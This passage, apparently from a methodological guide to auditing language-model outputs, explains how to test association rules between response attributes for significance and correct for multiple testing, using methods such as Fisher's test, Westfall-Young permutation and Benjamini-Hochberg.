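Earlier work required S above 3 and an error rate below 0.1, according to *AI-guided discovery of the invariant host response to viral pandemics*, which itself used stricter thresholds. D ⇒ W narrowly fails both of the earlier thresholds, with an S of 2.98 and an error rate of 0.103. M ⇒ W has an S of 8.3, but its error rate of 0.17 is far too high. D ⇒ M passes, with an S of 4 and no exceptions, and "M ⇒ does not refuse" passes with an S of 3.5. "D ⇒ does not refuse" also has no exceptions, but independence predicts only 1.2, so S is 1.1 and the rule fails. The test therefore distinguishes a combination that the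 model seems to avoid from one that is too rare to have turned up.

Dash (2026), in *BIRDNet*, replaces S with a binomial test on the number of exceptions, requiring a p-value below 10⁻⁶ and at most 5% exceptions. The method sets no minimum support for the two attributes together, so a pair that rarely occurs together can still yield a rule. D ⇒ M would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ under this test. However, Dash considers only attributes present in 5% to 95% of the rows, and D is present in 2%, so the method would exclude the rule.

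Dash also used the rules to decide which pairs of inputs to connect in a neural network that classified tissue samples and other biological data. On five of six datasets, a network with the pairs shuffled predicted at least as well, so rules that pass a very strict test against independence can be of little use for prediction.

The biological methods are also useful for deciding when a sparse autoencoder feature counts as present. They sort each gene's values and find the single step that fits them best, instead of using a fixed cutoff. *CANDiT* also ignores values close to the step. Treating activations this way would exclude many of the weak activations that create meaningless rules between features.

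### Which totals to hold fixed

Fisher's test is *conditional*, meaning that it holds the totals s(X) and s(Y) at their observed values, although a fresh set of 1,000 responses would almost certainly not contain exactly 206 referrals. An *unconditional* test lets totals vary as they would in new data. How the analyst collected the responses determines which totals should vary. For "clinician prompt ⇒ recommends a professional", the analyst decided how many clinicians' prompts to send, so only the total for the conclusion varies. For D ⇒ W, both totals vary.

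Conditional tests tend to be too cautious when counts are small. Suppose only three responses have an attribute that is unrelated to W. At a threshold of 0.05, Fisher's test can reject independence only if all three have W, which happens by chance 0.9% of the time. The risk of a false alarm is then much lower than the 5% the analyst accepted, so the test misses more real rules than it has to.

Unconditional tests reduce this loss, but they need values for the unknown rates of X and Y. Analysts usually estimate these from the same table, and defenders of Fisher's test reply that this makes the other tests conditional on the data too. Unconditional tests are also slow to compute. In *SPuManTE*, Pellegrina, Riondato and Vandin (2019) present a faster one for pattern mining. They argue that it is more appropriate there than Fisher's test because it makes fewer assumptions about how the data arose.

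The choice between Fisher's test and an unconditional test hardly matters for well-supported rules. In the example with 100 rows, Fisher's p-values are between about two and ten times the unconditional ones, and all of them are below 10⁻¹¹. For a rule about a rare category with a p-value near the threshold, the same factor could decide whether the rule is significant. The analyst should choose the test before seeing either p-value.

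### Several responses to one prompt

The tests above assume that each response is a separate piece of evidence, which is false when an audit samples each prompt several times. Suppose the 1,000 illustrative responses came from 500 prompts, with two responses each, and both responses to a prompt always had the same attributes. The second response would add no information, so the correct test would use 500 rows and halve every count. The p-value of D ⇒ W would rise from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, and that of R ⇒ W from 0.012 to 0.066, so R ⇒ W would no longer be significant.

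Real responses are usually less alike than this. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, then N responses, with m for each prompt, are worth roughly

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when we estimate a rate. In the mental health audit, each model gave 855 responses to 285 prompts. With a correlation of 0.8, these would be worth about 329.

A more general remedy is to resample whole prompts. To estimate the uncertainty in a rule's confidence, the analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, includes all the responses to each one drawn, recalculates the confidence, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results reflects variation both between and within prompts. If several prompts describe the same case, as in the mental health audit, the analyst should draw whole cases instead.

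This fails for a rule without exceptions, because every resampled table gives a confidence of 1. The exact lower bound still works if we count prompts instead of responses. If the 20 responses that name a dose came from 10 prompts, the bound for D ⇒ M would fall from 0.86 to 0.74.

The analyst can instead test independence by shuffling labels. When the premise is a prompt attribute, such as "comes from a clinician", all the responses to a prompt must keep the same label after the shuffle. When both sides are attributes of the response, two reasonable shuffles test different hypotheses. Moving a prompt's whole block of W labels to another prompt breaks any link between D and W, including one that exists only because some topics call for both. Shuffling W labels among the responses to each prompt preserves the effect of the topic, so a small p-value means the model tends to send users to a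 professional in the same responses where it names a dose. This second test requires more than one response per prompt.

If k of b shuffled tables show a link at least as strong as the real table's, then p is (k + 1)/(b + 1). With 999 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.001, which may not be low enough once the analyst corrects for testing many rules.

### Long responses have more of everything

A long response has more room for a dose, a warning, an apology and a list of sources, so attributes that are otherwise unrelated will tend to occur together. Suppose that half of 1,000 responses are long, and that two attributes each appear in 40% of the long ones and 5% of the short ones, independently within each group. If the attributes were independent across the whole table, we would expect 51 responses to have both, but here we would expect 81. The adjusted residual would be about 5.6, and Fisher's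 test would give a very small p-value. The attributes would be associated, but only because both are more common in long responses.

One way to allow for this is to compare the real table with random tables in which every response keeps its number of attributes and every attribute keeps its number of responses. *Swap randomization* produces such tables by repeatedly finding two responses, each with an attribute the other lacks, and exchanging those attributes. After enough exchanges, the table is close to a random draw from all tables with the same row and column totals. The analyst generates many tables this way and counts how often a rule's support is at least as high as in the real table.

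Hämäläinen and Webb warn that swapping makes sense only if the attributes are of a similar kind. In a table of model outputs, a swap could produce a response that contains a dose but no medical advice. D ⇒ M would then look remarkable only because the random tables are generated without regard to what the words mean. They also note that some tables allow few or no swaps, so even a real pattern in them gets a large p-value.

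Row totals are a poor substitute for length when the table has few columns. In the illustrative table, 700 responses have no attributes, so every random table must place the 200 M labels and 206 W labels in the other 300 rows. The two labels must then occur together in at least 106 responses, and would do so in about 137 if we scattered them at random among those rows. They actually occur together in 146, compared with the 41 expected under ordinary independence. The row totals therefore already account for most of the link between M and W, and a comparison that preserves them would make the rule look nearly worthless. With hundreds of columns, any one pair has little effect on the totals, so the method is much safer.

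*ALICE and the Caterpillar* (Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato, 2025) uses a null model that preserves more of the original table. For every pair of numbers i and j, it also fixes how many crosses are in both a row with i attributes and a column with j responses. In a table of model outputs, this would preserve any tendency for rare attributes to appear mainly in responses with many attributes. The paper's sampling method, Alice, makes a swap only if the two rows have equal totals or the two columns do.

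They compared Alice with ordinary swap randomization by counting the sets of items above a minimum support. A table of website clicks had 6,277 such sets. Alice's random tables averaged fewer than 5,000, which gave a p-value of 0.0002. Tables from ordinary swaps averaged nearly 32,000, which gave a p-value of 1. The count was therefore surprisingly high only when compared with Alice's tables. In a table of chess positions, where every row had the same number of items, the two methods agreed.

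Preti and colleagues generally favour null models that preserve more of the data, but they decided against fixing the support of every pair of items because usually very few other tables would satisfy that constraint. Such a null model would also be useless for testing a rule between two attributes, since the rule's support would be the same in every random table.

A single set of shuffled tables isn't enough to test productivity either. As Webb explains, testing whether "data miner" adds anything to "pregnant ⇒ oedema" requires tables that keep the link between pregnancy and oedema, while testing whether "pregnant" adds anything requires tables that break it.

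For a table with only a few columns, measuring length directly is simpler. The analyst can group the responses by word count, make the comparisons within each group, and combine them with Birch's test. This removes most of the effect of length without using the attributes as a measure of it. It can also remove too much, because a warning makes a response longer. A rule that fails after grouping is therefore worth rechecking before the analyst discards it.

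## Counting the candidate rules and guarding against any false one

The p-value of D ⇒ W, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, is overwhelming evidence if the analyst chose the rule in advance, but much weaker evidence if a program picked the rule out of ten million. To correct for the search, we need to know how many rules it could have returned.

### How many rules a table allows

Each attribute can be in the premise, in the conclusion or in neither, which gives 3^m arrangements of m attributes. Of these, 2^m have an empty premise, 2^m have an empty conclusion, and one has both. The number of rules with at least one attribute on each side is therefore

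$$3^m - 2^{m+1} + 1$$

This is 50 for four attributes and about 3.5 billion for 20. Many searches allow only one attribute in the conclusion. There are then m possible conclusions, each with 2^(m−1) − 1 possible premises, for a total of

$$m\,(2^{m-1} - 1)$$

There are 28 candidate rules for four attributes and 10,485,740 for 20. If all 20 attributes were unrelated, testing each rule at the 0.05 level could produce about 524,000 false rules.

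The strictest response is to limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of reporting at least one false rule. Hämäläinen and Webb recommend this when a false discovery would be intolerable or when most candidates are probably false. In exploratory work, researchers often use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which allows some of the reported rules to be false.

### Why a filter does not shrink the count

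If an analyst keeps only the rules with high confidence or lift and corrects for those alone, the correction is too weak. A false rule gets a small p-value by having unusually high confidence for its size, so the filter keeps the false rules most likely to pass the test.

Suppose 10,000 premises each cover 20 of the 1,000 illustrative responses, and none is related to W. By chance, about 30 of them will have W in at least half of their responses. Dividing 0.05 by 30 gives a threshold of 0.0017, which premises with 11 or more cases of W will pass. We should expect about six such premises, all giving false rules. Dividing 0.05 by 10,000 instead raises the minimum to 14 cases and lowers the expected number of false rules to 0.02.

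The count therefore has to include every rule the analyst would have reported if it had come out well. If the analyst tried three activation thresholds for a sparse autoencoder feature and kept the one that gave the best rules, the count includes the candidate rules from all three thresholds.

Hämäläinen and Webb consider a filter safe if, when the null hypothesis is true, the statistic used for filtering is independent of the test statistic. Fisher's test holds s(X) and s(Y) fixed, so an analyst can drop rare premises before counting the candidate rules. But the usual minimum support for a rule applies to s(XY), which is the number tested by Fisher's test. Dropping rules for having a low s(XY) therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the count of candidate rules.

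A confidence threshold can't replace the correction either. In *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011) tested 13,064 rules on a table of 1,000 German loan applicants, 70% of whom were good credit risks. They found 834 rules that predicted a good risk with confidence of at least 0.85 but had p-values above 10⁻⁴, too high to pass any of their corrections. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.9 would have removed most of these, but also 247 rules with p-values below 10⁻⁶.

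There is one way to correct only for the rules in the output, which is to build the search into the p-value. Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, run the whole search again on many random tables. The p-value of a pattern is then, roughly, the share of patterns found in the random tables that score at least as well. They correct these p-values for the number of patterns in the real output, which is valid if random tables satisfy

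$$P\big(\text{number of patterns} \times \text{smallest } p \le t\big) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

This always holds if the program returns a fixed number of patterns, such as the top 100. It can fail when the number varies, because a random table that yields only two patterns, both extreme, gets almost no correction.

### Dividing the threshold

The *Bonferroni correction* tests each of K candidate rules at significance level α/K. The probability that at least one false rule passes can't exceed the sum of the false rules' individual probabilities of passing, which is at most K × α/K = α. This bound holds no matter how the rules overlap.

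For the 28 candidates in the illustrative table, the threshold is 0.05/28, or 0.0018, and D ⇒ W passes easily. If the table had 16 more columns, the threshold would be 0.05/10,485,740, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, and the rule would narrowly fail on the same data. If 17 rather than 16 of the 20 responses that name a dose had sent the user to a professional, the p-value would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the rule would pass even with the extra columns.

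An analyst can legitimately reduce the number of candidate rules by restricting the search before seeing the data. The table below shows some possible restrictions, and its last column gives the minimum number of responses that must have the premise for a rule concluding W to pass, even if all of them have W.

| Search | Candidates | Threshold | Does D ⇒ W pass? | Smallest premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
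| 4 columns | 28 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | yes | 4 |
| 20 columns | 10,485,740 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | no | 12 |
| 20 columns, only W as conclusion | 524,287 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | yes | 11 |
| 20 columns, premises of one or two attributes | 3,800 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | 8 |
| 1,000 columns, premises of one attribute | 999,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | yes | 11 |
| 1,000 columns, premises of one or two attributes | 499,500,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no | 15 |

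A table with 1,000 columns from a sparse autoencoder needs a limit on premise length. Without one, there are about 5 × 10³⁰³ candidate rules. The smallest p-value Fisher's test can give for 1,000 responses is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁰, so no rule could pass a threshold corrected for that many candidates.

We count each rule once, even when it has to pass several tests. For example, the program reports "M and D ⇒ W" as productive only if the rule passes all three tests. If the rule is unproductive, at least one of the three null hypotheses is true, and the program can report the rule only by wrongly rejecting that hypothesis.

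Two refinements gain a little power. The Šidák correction replaces α/K with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), which for 28 candidates is 0.00183 instead of 0.00179, but its guarantee can fail if the false rules are negatively dependent. The Holm-Bonferroni method's guarantee holds under any dependence. It compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the illustrative table, nine of the 28 rules pass, so the threshold for the tenth is 0.05/19, or 0.0026. R ⇒ W, with a p-value of 0.012, still fails.

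Holm's method helps most when a large share of the candidates are true. It needs every p-value before it can start, so it is awkward to use during a search.

### Stricter thresholds for longer premises

The Bonferroni argument requires only that the thresholds add up to at most α. They don't have to be equal, so an analyst can give more lenient thresholds to the rules most likely to be true or useful, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the results.

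Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, applied this idea to pattern discovery and found that it increased the number of discoveries while keeping the same strict guarantee. One version, which Hämäläinen and Webb describe, shares α equally among the possible lengths and then among the candidates of each length. If S_L is the number of candidates of length L, and L_max is the greatest length allowed, each candidate of length L has the threshold

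$$\alpha_L = \frac{\alpha}{L_{\max}\,S_L}$$

With 20 columns and one attribute in the conclusion, premises have between 1 and 19 attributes. There are 380 rules with a one-attribute premise, so each has a threshold of 0.05/(19 × 380), or 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. That is over 1,000 times the Bonferroni threshold, and D ⇒ W passes. The threshold is 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two attributes and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for three. It is stricter than Bonferroni's only for premises of 7 to 12 attributes, which are the most numerous. (Premises of 13 or more also get lenient thresholds, because there are few of them, but hardly any responses would satisfy one.)

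Layering suits model outputs because few people could act on a rule with nine conditions. However, a long rule can fail while a shorter one with a larger p-value passes. If a behaviour occurs only when five conditions hold together, its rule is somewhat harder to detect under layering than a rule with one condition, but still easier to detect than under plain Bonferroni.

*Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that lets the user state which patterns are more useful. Each time the method accepts a pattern, it stops considering the less useful ones, which leaves more of the error budget for the rest. It found more useful patterns than a standard method in all five tests on real data. But its guarantee assumes that the p-values of true and false patterns are independent, which the paper ensures by using patterns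 that never share a row. An ordinary rule search would not meet this condition, since M and "M and D" share 20 responses in the illustrative table.

### Premises too rare to count

A premise that covers three responses can't produce strong evidence, whatever those responses contain. If X covers x responses, with x no greater than s(W), the smallest p-value that Fisher's test can give X ⇒ W is the one obtained when all x responses have W:

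$$\psi(x) = \binom{s(W)}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

When W occurs in 206 of 1,000 responses, ψ(7) is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and ψ(11) is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. A premise must hold in at least 12 responses to meet the threshold for 20 columns, 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, because ψ(12) is 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. A two-sided test that doubles the p-value would require 13.

The minimum number of responses a premise must cover depends on how common the conclusion is. For D, which has 20 cases, the minimum is only five. For "does not refuse", which is true of 94% of responses, it is about 265. The rule "M ⇒ does not refuse" would therefore fail at this threshold, even though none of the 200 responses with medical advice is a refusal.

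In 1990 Robert Tarone saw that a correction can ignore the hypotheses that could never pass. Call a rule *testable* at the threshold δ if its smallest possible p-value is no greater than δ, and let k(δ) be the number of testable rules. Untestable rules can't cause false reports, so the family-wise error rate is at most δ × k(δ). We can therefore use the largest threshold that satisfies

$$\delta \times k(\delta) \le \alpha$$

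The right δ depends on how many rules are testable, but a higher δ makes more rules testable, so we have to search for the right value. Llinares López (2015) notes in *Exploiting discrete test statistics for significant pattern mining* that Tarone's own way of computing δ isn't feasible for pattern mining, because it requires the support of every possible set. In 2013 Terada and colleagues solved this with *LAMP*, the Limitless-Arity Multiple-testing Procedure. Because ψ falls as x rises, the testable rules are essentially those whose premises reach some minimum support, and standard algorithms list these efficiently.

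Suppose that in a table with 20 columns and W as the only conclusion, 5,000 premises cover at least six responses and 3,200 cover at least seven. If LAMP included premises that cover only six responses, δ would have to be at least ψ(6), which is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 5,000 × 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.36 is far above the 0.05 limit. With a minimum of seven, 3,200 × ψ(7) is 0.046, which is within the limit. The threshold is then 0.05/3,200, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ for Bonferroni over all 524,287 premises. A rule with no exceptions passes with seven cases, whereas Bonferroni would require eleven.

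The original LAMP started from a high minimum support and lowered it step by step, repeating the search each time. Later versions start at 1 and raise it whenever δ × k(δ) gets too large, so they need only one search.

The same idea can change a result in the small illustrative table. Suppose the analyst had chosen W as the only conclusion from the start. M, D and R can form seven premises, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0071 and R ⇒ W fails. But no response combines R with M or D, so three of the seven premises are untestable. Counting only the other four raises the threshold to 0.0125, and R ⇒ W narrowly passes.

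LAMP and most of its successors assume a single conclusion fixed in advance. If several attributes can be conclusions, the safe approach is to divide α equally among them and run the procedure separately for each. The analyst shouldn't pool the testable rules, because a column that is a conclusion in one rule also helps determine which premises exist for another.

### Closed sets as hypotheses

The premises of "D ⇒ W" and "D and M ⇒ W" cover the same 20 responses, so the two rules are the same test and the correction should count them once. We can do this by counting only closed premises, as Liu and colleagues did. For W, this reduces the four testable premises to three (M, "M and D", and R) and raises the threshold to 0.017.

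This is valid only if the analyst finds the closed sets without using the conclusion's column. If all 20 responses that name a dose had W, then closing "D and M" in the full table would add W, and the premise would disappear from the list just when the rule had no exceptions. The number of tests would then depend on their results. We also can't count only the rules in a basis, because whether a rule belongs to the basis depends on the conclusion's column.

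Closed sets remove only exact duplicates. If two premises cover the same 99 responses and the second also covers one more, they count as two hypotheses, even though their p-values will nearly always be close.

### Finding the threshold by shuffling

When premises overlap heavily, their false alarms tend to come together, so the chance of at least one is lower than Bonferroni assumes. The *Westfall-Young* method measures this chance directly. For rules concluding W, it works as follows:

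1. Shuffle the W labels among the responses and leave every other column alone. This keeps all the overlaps between premises but breaks their links to W.
2. Calculate the p-value of every premise in the shuffled table and record the smallest. Any rule that passes in this table is false, so the table produces a false report exactly when its smallest p-value is at or below the threshold.
3. Repeat this many times and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the shuffled tables produce a false report. With 1,000 shuffles, this is about the 50th smallest of the recorded values.

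In the loan data, Liu and colleagues obtained a threshold of 1.83 × 10⁻⁵ with the method, compared with 3.83 × 10⁻⁶ with Bonferroni. The 13,064 overlapping rules therefore needed the same correction as about 2,700 non-overlapping ones.

The method calculates p-values with Fisher's test and uses shuffles only to find the 5% point of the smallest p-value, which 1,000 shuffles can locate reasonably well. A permutation test of a single rule, by contrast, would need millions of shuffles to work with tiny p-values. If the table has several responses to each prompt, both the p-values and the shuffles have to account for that.

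The guarantee depends on *subset pivotality*, which means that the p-values of the false rules have the same joint distribution whether or not other rules are true. This matters because the shuffled tables contain no true rules, while the real table presumably contains some. Shuffling W also tests only independence, so Bonferroni or layered thresholds remain the practical choice for testing productivity.

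The random tables can also come from methods other than shuffling one column. Preti and colleagues (2025) describe the same step using their own null model, and they still regard Bonferroni as too weak for knowledge discovery.

### Making the shuffles affordable

A direct implementation of the method repeats the whole search thousands of times. Terada and colleagues shortened it with *FastWY*, which again uses the minimum p-value. For each shuffled table, FastWY starts with the most common premises and works towards rarer ones, stopping once it has found a p-value smaller than any remaining premise could reach.

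FastWY still needs either a separate search for each shuffle or enough memory to store which responses satisfy each premise. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) avoids both with an algorithm called Westfall-Young light. The algorithm starts with a lenient threshold and goes through the premises once, calculating each premise's p-value in all the shuffled tables before moving to the next. Considering another premise can only lower the smallest p-value in a table, so the estimated error rate at a given threshold never falls. As soon as more than 5% of the tables have a false report, the algorithm tightens the threshold, raises the minimum support to match, and continues without going back to earlier premises.

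It also saves work by not computing every recorded minimum exactly, since only the lowest 5% affect the threshold. Shuffling doesn't change the totals, so a premise's p-value depends only on how many of its responses have W. The algorithm can calculate the few possible values once and look them up for every shuffle. It also excludes premises that are too common to be testable, which LAMP counts unnecessarily. For example, a premise that 990 of the 1,000 illustrative responses satisfy can't reach a p-value below about 0.1 for W.

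### What the experiments found

The true rules in a real table are unknown, so Liu and colleagues tested the corrections on synthetic tables. Each had 2,000 rows, two equally common classes, and 40 attributes with two to eight values each. In the first experiment the data were entirely random. Without correction, every table produced at least one false rule when the minimum support was 200 or lower. Bonferroni and Westfall-Young both kept the error rate at about 5%.

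They then planted one true rule, covering 400 rows, in each of 100 tables. No correction could find the rule when its confidence was 0.55, barely above the class's 50% rate, but all of them could when it was 0.70. At 0.60, Westfall-Young found it in nearly every table and Bonferroni in only 44. A third approach, checking selected rules on a holdout, found it less often than either.

Westfall-Young also had a surprisingly high error rate in one setting. At a confidence of 0.70, half of the tables contained at least one rule that the researchers classed as false, although the average was about one such rule per table. They suggest that the planted rule disturbed the rest of the data. If 280 of the 400 rows it covers belong to one class, then only 720 of the other 1,600 do, or 45%. A premise that covers only those other rows is weakly associated with the opposite class. At least some of these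 "false" rules therefore reflect a real but unintended dependence.

Westfall-Young could take tens of times as long as Bonferroni, and whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the data. In two of the four real tables that Liu and colleagues tried, over 80% of the p-values were below 10⁻¹², and the corrections gave similar results. In a table of thyroid patients, over 30% of the rules had p-values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². About half of these rules passed the Westfall-Young correction, and none passed Bonferroni.

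Llinares López and colleagues measured how much LAMP loses by ignoring overlap. With a target of 5%, its actual family-wise error rate was between a half and a hundredth of the target, depending on the dataset. An error rate far below the target means the threshold was stricter than necessary and probably excluded real patterns.

They also compared the speed of Westfall-Young light and FastWY in 20 tests on tables of items, using 10,000 shuffles. Westfall-Young light was about 1,000 times faster in six tests, 100 times faster in three and 10 times faster in five. In the other six, FastWY ran out of memory. The comparison was reasonably fair, since they had rewritten FastWY in the same programming language and made it hundreds of times faster than the original. They recommend 10,000 shuffles, but found that 1,000 may be enough when time is short.

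Speed is unlikely to matter for an audit of 1,000 responses and 20 columns. With 3,200 testable premises, 10,000 shuffles require 32 million p-values, and the program can look up nearly all of them. Speed matters more for tables with thousands of columns.

Even a strict correction can leave far too many rules to read. In *Efficient Mining of the Most Significant Patterns with Permutation Testing*, Pellegrina and Vandin counted the significant patterns in 19 datasets at a family-wise error rate of 5%. Eleven datasets had more than 500,000, and seven of those had more than ten million. A breast cancer dataset with 12,773 rows and 1,129 items had only six. Most of the millions of patterns are presumably unproductive variations on far fewer real dependencies.

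The TopKWY algorithm returns only the k most significant patterns, with the same guarantee. It examines premises from the most common to the rarest, so it never reaches an untestable one. When asked for up to a million patterns, it was at least twice as fast as Westfall-Young light on 15 of the 19 datasets and at least ten times as fast on nine. On six datasets, Westfall-Young light took more than 11 days, while TopKWY took less than one day.

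A variant of TopKWY limits the probability of reporting g or more false patterns instead of one or more. It records the g-th smallest p-value in each shuffled table instead of the smallest. With g = 5, for example, an analyst could say with 95% confidence that at most four of the reported rules are false. That is probably enough for most lists that someone will check by hand.

### Bounding every support at once

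All these methods determine which rules pass one test. Another approach finds a margin of error ε that holds for every support at once. The analyst can then filter, rank and choose rules in any way after seeing the data, because the guarantee covers all of them.

The simplest version combines the Bonferroni argument with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed share can be from the true one. For K sets of attributes and n independent responses,

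$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 responses, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one set chosen in advance and 9.4 points for all 2²⁰ sets over 20 columns. For all sets over 1,000 columns it is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Matteo Riondato and Eli Upfal replaced the number of sets with a measure of their complexity, the *VC dimension*. This is the largest number d of responses such that, for every possible selection from them, some set of attributes is present in exactly the selected responses. To pick out every selection that includes a given response takes 2^(d−1) different sets, all contained in that response. The response must therefore have at least d attributes (leaving aside the empty set). So the VC dimension can't exceed the number of attributes in the longest response, however many columns the table has. The margin becomes

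$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)}$$

where C is a constant. If C is 0.5 and no response can have more than 10 attributes, the margin for 1,000 responses is about 8 points, even with 1,000 columns. That is a huge improvement on 59, but still four times the support of D.

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, bound leverage instead of support and use the data to get a tighter result. Their algorithm, FSR, keeps the premises as they are, assigns the conclusion at random in b copies of the table, and records the largest leverage in each copy. Westfall-Young needs thousands of shuffles because it estimates the extreme 5% of such values. FSR needs only their average, $\bar{d}$, to which it adds a margin. If the totals are fixed, a rule passes when its leverage is at least

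$$\varepsilon = \bar{d} + \sqrt{\frac{2\omega \ln(4/\alpha)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2bn}}$$

where ω is 1 − P(Y) multiplied by P(Y) or by the share of responses with the most common premise, whichever is smaller. Another version lets the totals vary, which ordinary shuffling can't do. Pellegrina and Vandin designed FSR for very large tables, including one with 11 million rows, where even a single search is slow.

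For rules concluding W in the illustrative table, ω is 0.794 × 0.2, or 0.159, and the middle term is 0.037. With 100 random tables, the last term is 0.005 and the average adds a few thousandths, so the threshold is about 0.045. M ⇒ W passes, with a leverage of 0.105. D ⇒ W fails because its leverage is only 0.012. Even if all 20 responses that name a dose had W, its leverage would be 0.016, and it would still fail. D ⇒ W could pass only if the table had more than 10,000 responses in the same proportions, whereas Fisher's test with a Bonferroni correction for all 28 candidates accepts it with 1,000.

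## Limiting the share of false rules among those reported

When an analyst plans to read the responses behind every reported rule, a few false rules do little harm. Each one wastes some reading time and then comes off the list. A threshold strict enough to exclude every false rule may do more harm, because it also hides real ones. For this kind of exploratory audit it makes more sense to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false rules among those reported:

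$$\text{FDR} = \text{average of}\;\; \frac{\text{false rules reported}}{\max(\text{rules reported},\,1)}$$

The right standard depends on how much harm a false rule would do. *Statistical Emerging Pattern Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (Komiyama, Ishihata and colleagues) contrasts genome association studies, where one false discovery can cause severe harm, with online sales data, where a few are tolerable. In an audit, a list of leads for someone to investigate is more like the sales data. A rule that a developer will publish as a fact about a model, or use to hold back a release, needs the family-wise guarantee.

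The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical audits, so any one list may contain a larger share of false rules. It also applies only to the whole list. If two of 40 reported rules are false and the analyst presents only the three most surprising, those three could easily include both false ones. A family-wise guarantee still holds for such a selection because it covers every rule on the list.

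### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{K}\,\alpha$$

where α is now the tolerated share of false rules. It then reports the k rules with the smallest p-values. The table below applies it to five illustrative rules with α = 0.05. The last column gives the limits for a stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure.

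| k | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports four rules, whereas Bonferroni would report one, using a threshold of 0.01 for all five. The rule with a p-value of 0.033 is above its own limit, but the procedure still reports it because the next rule meets its limit. To see why this is reasonable, suppose all five rules were false. A cutoff of 0.038 would then let through 5 × 0.038 = 0.19 rules on average, which is 4.75% of the four reported. A cutoff of 0.033 would let through 0.165, or 5.5% of three.

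The procedure also changes a result in the illustrative table of 1,000 responses. Nine of the 28 candidate rules have p-values of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ or less. R ⇒ W and its reversal come next, both with a p-value of 0.012. The limit for the eleventh rule is 0.05 × 11/28, or 0.0196, so both pass, although R ⇒ W failed under Bonferroni and Holm. With 20 columns and 10,485,740 candidates, D ⇒ W would also pass, because the same nine rules would still be among the candidates and would raise the limit from 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ to at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸.

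The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent, but rules from one table overlap heavily. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli gave a version that is valid under any dependence. It divides every limit by

$$c(K) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$$

This is 2.28 for five rules, 3.93 for 28 and about 16.7 for 10,485,740. With this correction, only one of the five rules passes, and R ⇒ W fails again in the table of 28 candidates. Komiyama and colleagues point out that Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves considered the correction very often unnecessary and too conservative. Benjamini-Hochberg is probably good enough for a list that someone will check by hand.

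### Ten rewordings of one true rule

The false discovery rate counts rules, and a table can express one finding as many rules. Each additional true rule raises the number of false rules allowed, a problem the family-wise error rate doesn't have.

Suppose an analyst tests 100 rules at α = 0.05. One is true and has a tiny p-value, and the other 99 are false, with independent p-values. A second rule needs a p-value of at most 0.001 to be reported too, and the chance of reporting at least one false rule is about 10%. If the analyst also tests nine rewordings of the true rule, such as its reversal and versions with redundant attributes in the premise, these are true and have tiny p-values as well. An eleventh rule then needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 11/109, or 0.0050, and the chance of reporting at least one false rule rises to about 39%.

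The false discovery rate is still only 4.5%, because each of the ten true rules counts separately towards the total. If the ten are counted as one finding, the expected share of false findings rises to about 22%. The illustrative table has a milder case, since the nine rules that helped R ⇒ W to pass all concern the same three attributes, M, D and W.

Redundancy on this scale is normal. Dalleiger and Vreeken (2022), in *Discovering Significant Patterns under Sequential False Discovery Control*, planted 50 patterns in synthetic data and ran three miners with family-wise control, including LAMP and Westfall-Young light. All three reported orders of magnitude more patterns. The extra ones were mostly subsets and combinations of the planted patterns, so they weren't exactly wrong. Under family-wise control they only waste the reader's time, but if the miners had controlled the false discovery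 rate instead, the extra patterns would also have allowed more false ones into the results.

Merging duplicates after the test doesn't help, because the false rules have already passed under the relaxed limit. It is better to merge duplicates before the test, by testing each pair of attributes in only one direction and counting each closed premise once. Testing whether a rule improves on its simpler versions also helps, because a rewording that adds nothing should fail that test.

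### Choosing which premises to test

A correction for the family-wise error rate can leave out premises too rare to pass. This is harder when controlling the false discovery rate, because the limit for each rule depends on how many others pass, which is unknown before the test. Leaving out these premises is known to be valid for independent patterns, but Komiyama and colleagues note that nobody has established its validity for dependent ones.

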